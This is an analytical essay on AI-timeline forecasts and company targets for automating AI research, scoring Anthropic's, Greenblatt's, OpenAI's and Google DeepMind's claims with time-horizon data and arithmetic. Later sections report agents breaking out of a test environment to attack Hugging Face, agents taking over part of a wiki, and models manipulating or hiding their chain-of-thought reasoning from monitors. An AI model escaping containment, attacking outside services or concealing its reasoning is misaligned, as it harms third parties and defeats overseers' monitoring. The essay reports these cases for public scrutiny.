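Greenblatt's figures imply a horizon of about 3 hours on METR's tasks in October 2025. He extrapolated to 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at an 80% success rate. Going from 3 hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings in 14 months, or one roughly every six months. Sixteen hours is two working days, but for the table's timeline to hold, AIs would have to be handling many months of work by September.

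He also thought these horizons overstated what the models could do inside an AI company, where the work is messier than METR's tasks, so he halved the figures to get his estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this caution. METR times skilled professionals, but they start each task without prior context. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might do the same work much faster.

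Powerful AI would also require automating more than engineering. Greenblatt estimated that making a company's engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research depends on much besides engineering. And the last few skills that AIs lack may be the hardest to train. So he thought that even if AIs took over all the engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

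Greenblatt agreed with the objection that AI will speed up AI research and bend the trend upwards, but he expected this only once AIs are considerably more capable. In response to the objection that a breakthrough could break the trend, he said he thought breakthroughs that large come about once a decade in the automation of software engineering. He had more sympathy for people who distrust the trend altogether. In eighteen months, AIs had gone from barely doing software work on their own to being decent at it. Companies had not yet concentrated on long tasks, and might progress quickly once they did. Greenblatt conceded that the time horizon had a short record as a forecasting tool, and that people might have chosen it because it happened to make a neat line. He gave about a 15% chance that engineers would become more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

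Amodei's reasoning starts from a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he said in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held. Roughly, the hypothesis is that AI improves mainly because developers add computing power and data, and that clever new methods matter much less. His interviewer pointed out that for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, there is no publicly known law linking the amount of training to the results. Anthropic may have found such a relationship internally. If so, outsiders can't examine one of the reasons for its forecast.

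### Scoring the two forecasts

Suppose that Anthropic meant 50%, and that Greenblatt's test decides the matter on 1 July 2027. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are already known:

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI has arrived | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.8836 | 0.0036 |

Greenblatt will get either a nearly perfect score or a terrible one.

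Whether powerful AI arrives by early 2027 will also be evidence about whose view of AI progress is better. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability each gave to what happens. Greenblatt gave arrival a 6% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the evidence will favour Greenblatt's view by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1, and someone who began with no preference between the two views would end up about 65% confident in his. If it does arrive, the evidence will favour Anthropic's view by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1, and the same person would end up about 89% confident in Anthropic's.

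So if powerful AI does not arrive by early 2027, that should count only mildly against Anthropic, and even less if by "expect" it meant "could". If Anthropic's probability was 25%, non-arrival would favour Greenblatt by only 0.94/0.75, or 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A company can avoid most of the consequences of a bad forecast by not stating a probability.

### Ninety per cent of the code

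In March 2025 Amodei also made a much shorter-term forecast, which Greenblatt quotes in full. Amodei thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. How accurate the forecast was depends greatly on whether Amodei meant Anthropic's code or everyone's when he said "the code". If he meant Anthropic's, he may have been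 only about four months late, which is good by the standards of technology forecasts.

Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, a lower figure than the one Axios had reported four months before. The difference is presumably due to what each figure counts rather than a decline in Claude's ability. Anthropic's measured share was still short of "essentially all" two months after the second deadline, but that half of the forecast was not false because it was hedged with "we may be".

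Even an exact share would reveal little about progress towards powerful AI. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% from Claude at a time when it was probably writing most of their code. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If writing code takes up a share w of an engineer's time, and AI does a share s of the writing instantly, the engineer works faster by a factor of

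1 / (1 − w × s)

Suppose w is a quarter. The engineer is then 1.29 times as fast when AI writes 90% of the code, and 1.33 times as fast when it writes all of it, because the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. The formula leaves out the time engineers spend reading what the AI wrote, and the possibility that AI writes more lines than the job needs. Greenblatt's milestones avoid the problem by measuring how long a task AIs can complete and how much faster the engineers become.

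### The record of 2026

AI progress got ahead of many forecasts early in the year. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that most of the tasks behind its original figures had taken human contractors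 eight hours or less.

METR then added much longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours now looks good, and Greenblatt's forecast of 16 looks low.

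Greenblatt's error was smaller than it seems, because going from 16 hours to 27 takes three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace. He also had a faster rate available. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written that August, he put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. Starting from 3 hours in October 2025, a doubling every 135 days gives about 27 hours after 14 months, so the models improved at roughly the 2025 pace.

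However, the 16 and the 27 are not strictly comparable. Greenblatt was forecasting results on METR's old tasks, and when METR (2026) revised them in January, it cautioned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, they lower the measured figure, and Greenblatt's forecast might have looked worse on the old tasks.

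The human times are uncertain too. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this kind of uncertainty included. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes Greenblatt's 16. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

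A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling is equal, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend the long-run trend are based partly on progress from that easier stretch.

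Even so, the benchmark is not close to the milestones. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 110 hours, or just under three working weeks, by 1 July 2027. The table's milestone for September 2026 was AIs completing most tasks that take many months.

Work inside the companies tests the milestones more directly, and the models look weaker there. In November OpenAI published measurements of how its own researchers use AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), AI agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On this evidence, OpenAI had not yet reached the table's March 2026 milestone, and even Greenblatt's modest forecast of nearly day-long tasks by December was too high. His rule of halving METR's figure would have predicted tasks of more than 13 hours.

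*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from the same data that benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam estimated METR horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the ECI, a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam considers the objections that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The second is hard to test because Anthropic has not published data of the same quality.

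METR's newer tasks also show a weakness in AI models' judgement, which matters because the definition of powerful AI covers most intellectual fields. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

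Yet one piece of evidence fits Anthropic's forecast surprisingly well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its historical pace. Starting from that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. Greenblatt thought that a 70% speed-up like this would require engineers to work ten times faster. By his arithmetic, Anthropic would already be past the September row, an outcome he had considered unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. Either Anthropic is far ahead, or AI is speeding up research by some route other than the long, independent tasks that Greenblatt chose to track.

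### Later dates

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further off. He repeated his 2024 definition and presented the timing as something he had already written in the earlier essay. However, the earliest possible arrival had moved from the start of 2026, about 15 months after the October 2024 essay, to the start of 2027, a year after the new one. The later end of the 1–2 year range, January 2028, is well after Anthropic's "early 2027".

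Some news coverage then changed the strength of the claim, as Anthropic's web page had done the year before. Fortune (2026) kept Amodei's caution, writing that such systems may appear as soon as the next one to two years. Axios wrote of his "strong belief" that within a year or two "we will face" a country of geniuses. Someone who read only Axios would think Amodei had firmly forecast this by January 2028.

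In September 2026 Amodei warned of swarms of AI agents within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. The sixth property in his definition of powerful AI was many copies working together, so the warning partly overlaps with the forecast. But it does not restate the forecast, because a swarm could be dangerous even if none of its agents matched a Nobel laureate.

Clark made what amounts to a larger revision. In September 2025 he confirmed Anthropic's date, but he later gave a 30% chance of a model in 2027 that can train its own successor. Greenblatt's test requires powerful AI to be able to do all of AI research, so Clark's estimate implies a less than 30% chance that powerful AI arrives in the first half of 2027, unless he thought it likely to arrive in 2026.

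Some outsiders' forecasts have moved closer to Anthropic's. As recently as August 2026, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. By November, all of them thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives a longer timeline of up to four years.

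If these forecasters are right, powerful AI might arrive in October 2027, for example. Anthropic's forecast would then be off by only a few months and closer than almost anyone else's, but its Brier score would be the same as if powerful AI had never arrived. A forecast can get credit for a near miss only if it spreads its probability over several dates. Clark's separate figures for 2027 and the end of 2028 partly do this, but Anthropic's official forecast gives a single date without a probability.

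## OpenAI's dated targets for automating AI research

OpenAI has also published dates without probabilities, but it calls them goals. Jakub Pachocki and chief executive Sam Altman announced two of them in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026, Pachocki planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a great deal of computing power. By March 2028, he planned to have "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

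Altman then stated both goals more loosely, saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also warned, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

Later in the livestream, a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was much more useful to set a dated goal and define it than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. This is a good reason to set dated goals, as long as the company defines them, but he and Pachocki had described each system only briefly in the presentation.

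Journalists had to guess at the details OpenAI left out. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* suggested the intern might read a paper, compare it with other work and point out what was new. It also assumed that OpenAI would offer the intern to the public, although Pachocki had talked about speeding up OpenAI's own researchers. A newsletter from The Information called the goals a "very specific prediction", though they were specific mainly about the months.

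### What counted as an intern

In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) gave a partial definition of the intern, describing it as a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. That spring, a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone. His answer, published in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (The Transcript Desk), did not include a test. Pachocki distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long the system could work alone and how exactly someone had to specify the task. He said an intern could carry out a specific idea for improving a model but could not respond to an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment".

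So OpenAI did not invent the "few days" in September to fit its results. But it had not set the details that would make the target testable, such as which tasks the system had to complete, how many, and with how much help. OpenAI also dropped two of the original conditions. The intern no longer had to accelerate OpenAI's researchers "meaningfully", or to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI), a condition Altman had included in a summary of the livestream.

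The target was also less ambitious than it sounded. In October 2025 Pachocki put the time horizon of current models at about five hours, judging by their results in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, OpenAI needed a horizon of 24 hours eleven months later. That takes 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. Greenblatt had estimated that horizons were doubling every four and a half months in 2025, so OpenAI could meet the target by staying roughly on trend. (The comparison is loose, because competition problems are much tidier than research.)

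### The June roadmap

On 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out three goals for OpenAI in *Built for broad benefit*: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They now described March 2028 differently, stating an "internal belief" that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its staff. A significant fraction might be a fifth, which is far short of a fully automated researcher.

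They also forecast that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", but did not say how to measure this.

Readers could dismiss the roadmap as public relations. It opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and Business Today (2026) reported that on 9 June, the day after the date on the roadmap, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale. Reports suggested that the company could seek a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

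The charge seems fair for most of the document. It makes the attractive promise of a personal AGI for everyone, but doesn't define it or give a date. The charge fits the passages on automated research less well, because a company trying to excite investors would be unlikely to weaken its most exciting target, or to call for an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary. Lawyers may have asked for softer wording before the share sale, but that is only a guess.

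### The September announcement

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. By its definition, such a system "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, even tasks that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. With the announcement it published data on how its research organisation uses AI agents.

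| Measure | OpenAI's figure | Difficulty in interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June | Counts time spent, whether or not the work was useful |
| Median researcher's use of agents, mid-August | More than $600 a day | Uses the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs |
| Use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day | As above |
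| Experiments per active experimenter, August | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours, over six months | More than half needed at least one human intervention | An AI classifier judged success, and the data exclude unclear outcomes |
| High-level planning | A minimal share of the agents' output | Measures the amount of text, not its importance |

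OpenAI measured planning with a classification of AI research developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which has six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Writing research code was already the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring training runs also increased notably. People still chose the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

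Some less precise evidence is more informative. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no shift to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes suggest that agents were solving problems that used to take up colleagues' time, although troubleshooting is a small part of research.

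OpenAI's case is weakest on tasks that take a few days, the most demanding part of its definition. Its figure for human intervention covers only tasks of four to eight hours. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, told developers on 29 September that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. In November OpenAI put agents' success rate at 46% on delegated tasks of two to four hours. These two figures may count different kinds of task, but both suggest that agents often fail at work that takes much less than a few days.

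This doesn't refute the claim, because the definition requires only that the system "can" carry out such tasks and sets no success rate. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours for public models, a little over three working days, gives the claim some support, and METR's tasks were well specified, like those in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI therefore probably met its definition, at least if finishing such tasks about half the time is enough. Meeting it doesn't show whether OpenAI's research has become much faster.

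### Why agents' hours do not measure progress

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day that the human researchers worked, but OpenAI had written "effort". Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the ratio shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full agent-workday to the total, and four agents trying the same thing at once add four workdays.

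Spending has the same problem. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so an agent that needs twice as many tokens to reach the same answer looks twice as active by this measure. If agents became more wasteful and researchers kept using them, OpenAI's figures for hours and spending would both rise.

Some arithmetic shows how little the ratio of 3.1 settles. Let v be the value of an average agent-workday compared with a human one. The organisation's total labour, relative to humans working alone, is then

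1 + 3.1v

Agents add 31% to the labour if v is 0.1 and 155% if v is 0.5. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so extra labour gives diminishing returns. If progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, research would run 14% faster in the first case and 60% faster in the second. Both results are consistent with the published figure, and OpenAI has not published a value for v.

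OpenAI raised much of this itself. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its metrics, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. It wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but described this as an impression that many of its staff share and that is consistent with the data. Meaningful acceleration was Pachocki's original standard for the intern, and it is the part of the claim with the least evidence. Google DeepMind reported the next month that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress.

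No outsider can reproduce the internal figures, because they come from OpenAI's own logs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It advises readers to watch instead whether OpenAI releases better models faster. The pace of releases is useful evidence but hard to interpret, because extra computing power can also speed them up and safety concerns can delay them. OpenAI shelved an updated model that same month.

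Outsiders could more easily test the definition if OpenAI published a sample of the tasks that count as "a few days" of work. They could give the tasks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, which it had begun releasing a few days before the announcement, and see how often it succeeds. They still wouldn't know how much faster research was going at OpenAI.

### "An Alien Mind"

On the day OpenAI declared the target met, it also published a warning from its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple training step many times with an enormous amount of computing power, which produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. They can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Pachocki argues that developers can't assume such a mind will hold human principles, or apply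 them to new situations as a person would.

OpenAI's main way of checking what its models are doing is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki called the method promising but somewhat fragile. Eleven months later, he wrote that OpenAI could rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

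This disclosure is more valuable than the announcement about the intern, because Pachocki reported that a safety method he had promoted was getting weaker, and a company has little to gain from making that up.

Pachocki also writes in the essay that he has "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate internationally. He doesn't publish the internal results or specify how long he means by "much longer".

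In its post, OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It has set a date for an automated researcher but not for solving this safety problem. It promises to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and it had recently done so in part. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

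The post also has data on the effects of such restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that loss. The restriction therefore mostly moved work to other models, which matters to anyone designing a pause.

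Kahn finds Pachocki's argument circular because Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models is to defend against the dangers of other AI. Pachocki proposes combining slowdowns with more safety research, but he doesn't say what level of risk should trigger a slowdown.

Days before OpenAI argued for more public information about AI research, evidence emerged that its agents had taken over part of a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. According to Gear Live, OpenAI called the incident misalignment rather than a security breach, and said it was working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. The September data are detailed, but OpenAI chose what to include in them.

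### How much a met target proves

OpenAI had much more control over meeting its target than Anthropic has over whether powerful AI arrives by early 2027, which also depends on how difficult the technology turns out to be. OpenAI could concentrate its efforts on the target, interpret the wording and decide whether it had succeeded. In his essay, for example, Pachocki says he thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but that it gives this lower priority because automating AI research and alignment research is more urgent.

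Someone deciding how much to believe the announcement should ask how likely OpenAI was to make it if the intern fell short. Suppose OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time if a strict outside judge agreed, and 60% of the time if the judge did not. These numbers are invented. A reader who began at 50% should then move to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

If the announcement came instead from an outside panel that would wrongly declare success in only 10% of cases where the target was missed, the same reader should be about 90% confident that OpenAI had met it. An admission by OpenAI that it had missed the target would have been more convincing than its announcement of success, because the company had little reason to admit failure falsely.

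A company can also relabel a goal as a prediction afterwards. In October 2025, building an AI research intern was an internal goal that Altman thought plausible. By Constantin's account, Altman told developers in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal within 12 months. If OpenAI had failed, Altman could have pointed to his warning about missed goals.

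But targets are better evidence than forecasts of what a company is trying to do, and outsiders now know that OpenAI is organising its research around automating that research. A date also gives outsiders something to ask about. The podcast host asked Pachocki for a progress report about six months before the deadline. In July, when a reporter from The Information asked whether OpenAI was making progress towards the intern, the researcher Noam Brown replied that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern. By that standard, OpenAI had met its September target two months early. Saying nothing in September would have been conspicuous, and OpenAI published its figures, including some that made the intern look less impressive.

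Outsiders can ask about the March 2028 target in the same way, but they first need to settle which version they mean. Measured by working time, agents already did 3.1 out of every 4.1 days of work at OpenAI in August 2026, or about 76%. The company could use that figure to argue that AI already does the "significant fraction" of research described in its June roadmap, 19 months ahead of schedule. The October 2025 version, a system that delivers large research projects on its own, is much harder to meet, and current agents don't meet it because they do almost no high-level planning. OpenAI still has 15 months to choose a version and let someone else pick the projects for testing it.

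## Google DeepMind's report on whether AI speeds up its research

OpenAI published figures on how much work its agents did. In October 2026 Google DeepMind examined whether AI was making its models improve faster, which is closer to what outsiders want to know. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first model in the Gemini 4 family, concludes that there was no significant speed-up. Less than seven weeks after Google released that model, the head of Google DeepMind seemed to contradict the report in an interview.

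About five of the report's 217 pages deal with this question. Google put them in the chapter on loss of control, because faster AI research is a risk as well as an achievement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's warning that someone could misuse a model that accelerates AI progress, and so obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

Google's main finding is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means from the first idea to the finished model. Google also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings are compatible because the steps people still do can limit the speed of the whole process.

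### The General Capability Index

The evidence for the main finding is Google's General Capability Index, which combines the results of 123 AI models on 92 benchmarks into one number for each model. An index like this is useful because a single benchmark can't show whether the latest model is better once every new model gets nearly full marks on it.

Epoch AI publishes a similar index, the ECI, based on 41 benchmarks. Its method relies on overlaps. If model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link all three tests, and a statistical fit can estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. The usual formula for such a fit is

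score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Google's index probably works in much the same way, since Epoch AI developed its method with researchers from Google DeepMind, and with the company's funding.

Google's index has risen by about 0.1 a month. The trend stood at about 0.5 in autumn 2024, so for September 2026 it gives

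0.5 + 24 × 0.1 = 2.9

Argon scored 3.3, which is 0.4 above the line, or about four months of ordinary progress. Months are the better unit here because the point scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI, for example, chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. Only a change in the line's slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Most of the code, with people still steering

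Google also reported that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%) rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person, and agents made the other 12% or so more or less alone.

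If this 12% took the engineers no time and every other change took as long as before, they would finish their code changes 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 88%, or lower, because agents presumably get the easy changes. Either way, coding is only part of research, so research as a whole speeds up by less. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* calls this limit Amdahl's law.

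The data end too soon after the jump from 44% to 91% in five months to show whether heavy use of AI produces better models. If it did so quickly, the index should have started bending upwards by September. But companies take months to design and train a model, so code that agents wrote in September contributed little to a model released in October.

Google attributed Argon's lead over the trend to more computing power and to organisational investment. This is plausible. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a single model well above the trend looks more like the result of a bigger training run than of a gradual speed-up. To check the explanation, outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model. Epoch AI combines such data with its capability trend to estimate how far improved methods reduce the computing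 power needed to reach a given capability. Google could do the same for Gemini with its own records.

### Whether a straight line can rule out acceleration

A straight line can rule out some kinds of acceleration. Suppose AI makes research r times as fast for n months. The index then ends up above the old line by

0.1 × (r − 1) × n

If research had run at double speed for a year, Argon should have scored about 4.1, but its actual score was far lower. A doubling for four months, a 50% speed-up for eight months or a speed-up of a third for twelve would each have added the 0.4 that Google attributed to computing power and investment. A 10% speed-up from April to September would have added only 0.05, which nobody could detect on an index where one model can score 0.4 away from the trend line. Google's index is therefore good evidence against a large, long-lasting speed-up, but it provides little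 evidence about a small or recent one.

Google's trend line starts when progress was already fast. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. It also reports that the top score on that index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, which is about when Google's line begins. That is a reasonable baseline for measuring AI's contribution, since AI did little AI research in 2024, but "no acceleration" here means that Google DeepMind has kept up a pace well above that of 2022 and 2023.

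The result can also depend on which models go into the index. METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. Including the unreleased models rules this out. If Google's line rests mainly on released models, it could be missing the most recent change.

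AI could be contributing a great deal to research even if the index shows no change in the pace of progress. AI companies have kept up their pace by using ever more computing power and researchers, so a constant pace may need constantly growing effort. If AI now supplies some of that growth, progress would slow down without it. The index can't show what the pace would have been without AI's help.

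### Kavukcuoglu's interview

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken charge of Google DeepMind in August. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and quicker releases. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems now help Google's researchers to design and debug models, tune their settings and generate training data. Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs by itself, and he promised that humans would keep overseeing it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

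Kavukcuoglu's account may differ from the October report because he had later data. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November, and he will have seen results that weren't available in September. But Argon was one of the four models whose rapid release he was explaining, and the company had already given a different explanation for Argon. The four models also differ in how they trade speed against depth. Four launches in five weeks show that Google has become quick at turning its research into products, and AI coding agents might well help with that. The launches don't show that its best model is improving faster.

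Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something weaker by "recursive self-improvement" than many readers would assume. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines it as techniques that let AI systems contribute to improving later versions of themselves. Any company whose AI writes part of its code meets that definition, and Google's October finding that some research work is becoming automated would then support what he said. Under Anthropic's strict definition, in which a system develops its own successor without human help, the interview would have been an extraordinary announcement. Independent evidence makes the strict meaning unlikely, since Epoch AI's early conclusion in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, was that AI cannot yet do so.

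Experts also disagree about what such use of AI means. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Kavukcuoglu's statement is consistent with either view.

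But a looser definition removes only part of the conflict. In October Google attributed Argon's lead to computing power and investment, and in November Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help for gains that included Argon. Both could be right if AI's help kept progress on the line and extra computing power lifted Argon above it. The two accounts would also overlap if "organisational investment" includes building the AI tools that researchers use, as it might.

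The other possibility is that Google has different messages for different audiences. Regulators and safety researchers read its safety reports. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind checks its models against "critical capability levels" and decides what safeguards they need, so a finding that AI had sharply accelerated research could mean adding more. Readers of the *Financial Times* include investors and potential recruits, who are more likely to be impressed by such a finding. Kavukcuoglu also had reason to describe a recovery, since the August restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

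None of this shows that either statement was false. Kavukcuoglu most likely used the term loosely, and he may have chosen such a dramatic term for AI-assisted engineering because of his audience. Later data could also be part of the explanation.

### Evidence that would settle it

The next few scores on the index would help most. By March 2027, six months after the September figure, the possibilities are far enough apart to tell from one another:

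| What happened | Expected top score in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Argon was a lucky outlier and the old trend continues | 3.5 |
| Extra computing power gave a one-off lift and the old pace continues from there | 3.9 |
| The pace doubled from September 2026 | 4.5 |

A score near 4.5 would fit Kavukcuoglu's account best, but it wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because Google might have doubled its computing power again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes how Anthropic's safety policy deals with the same problem. Under that policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress only if capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and if the increase plausibly comes from automated research rather than from computing power or other inputs. Google could apply the same test and publish enough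 about its computing power for others to check the second condition.

Google could also test the models that followed Argon on the 74 engineering tasks used in its report. The results would show whether the models' ability to do such work had jumped since September.

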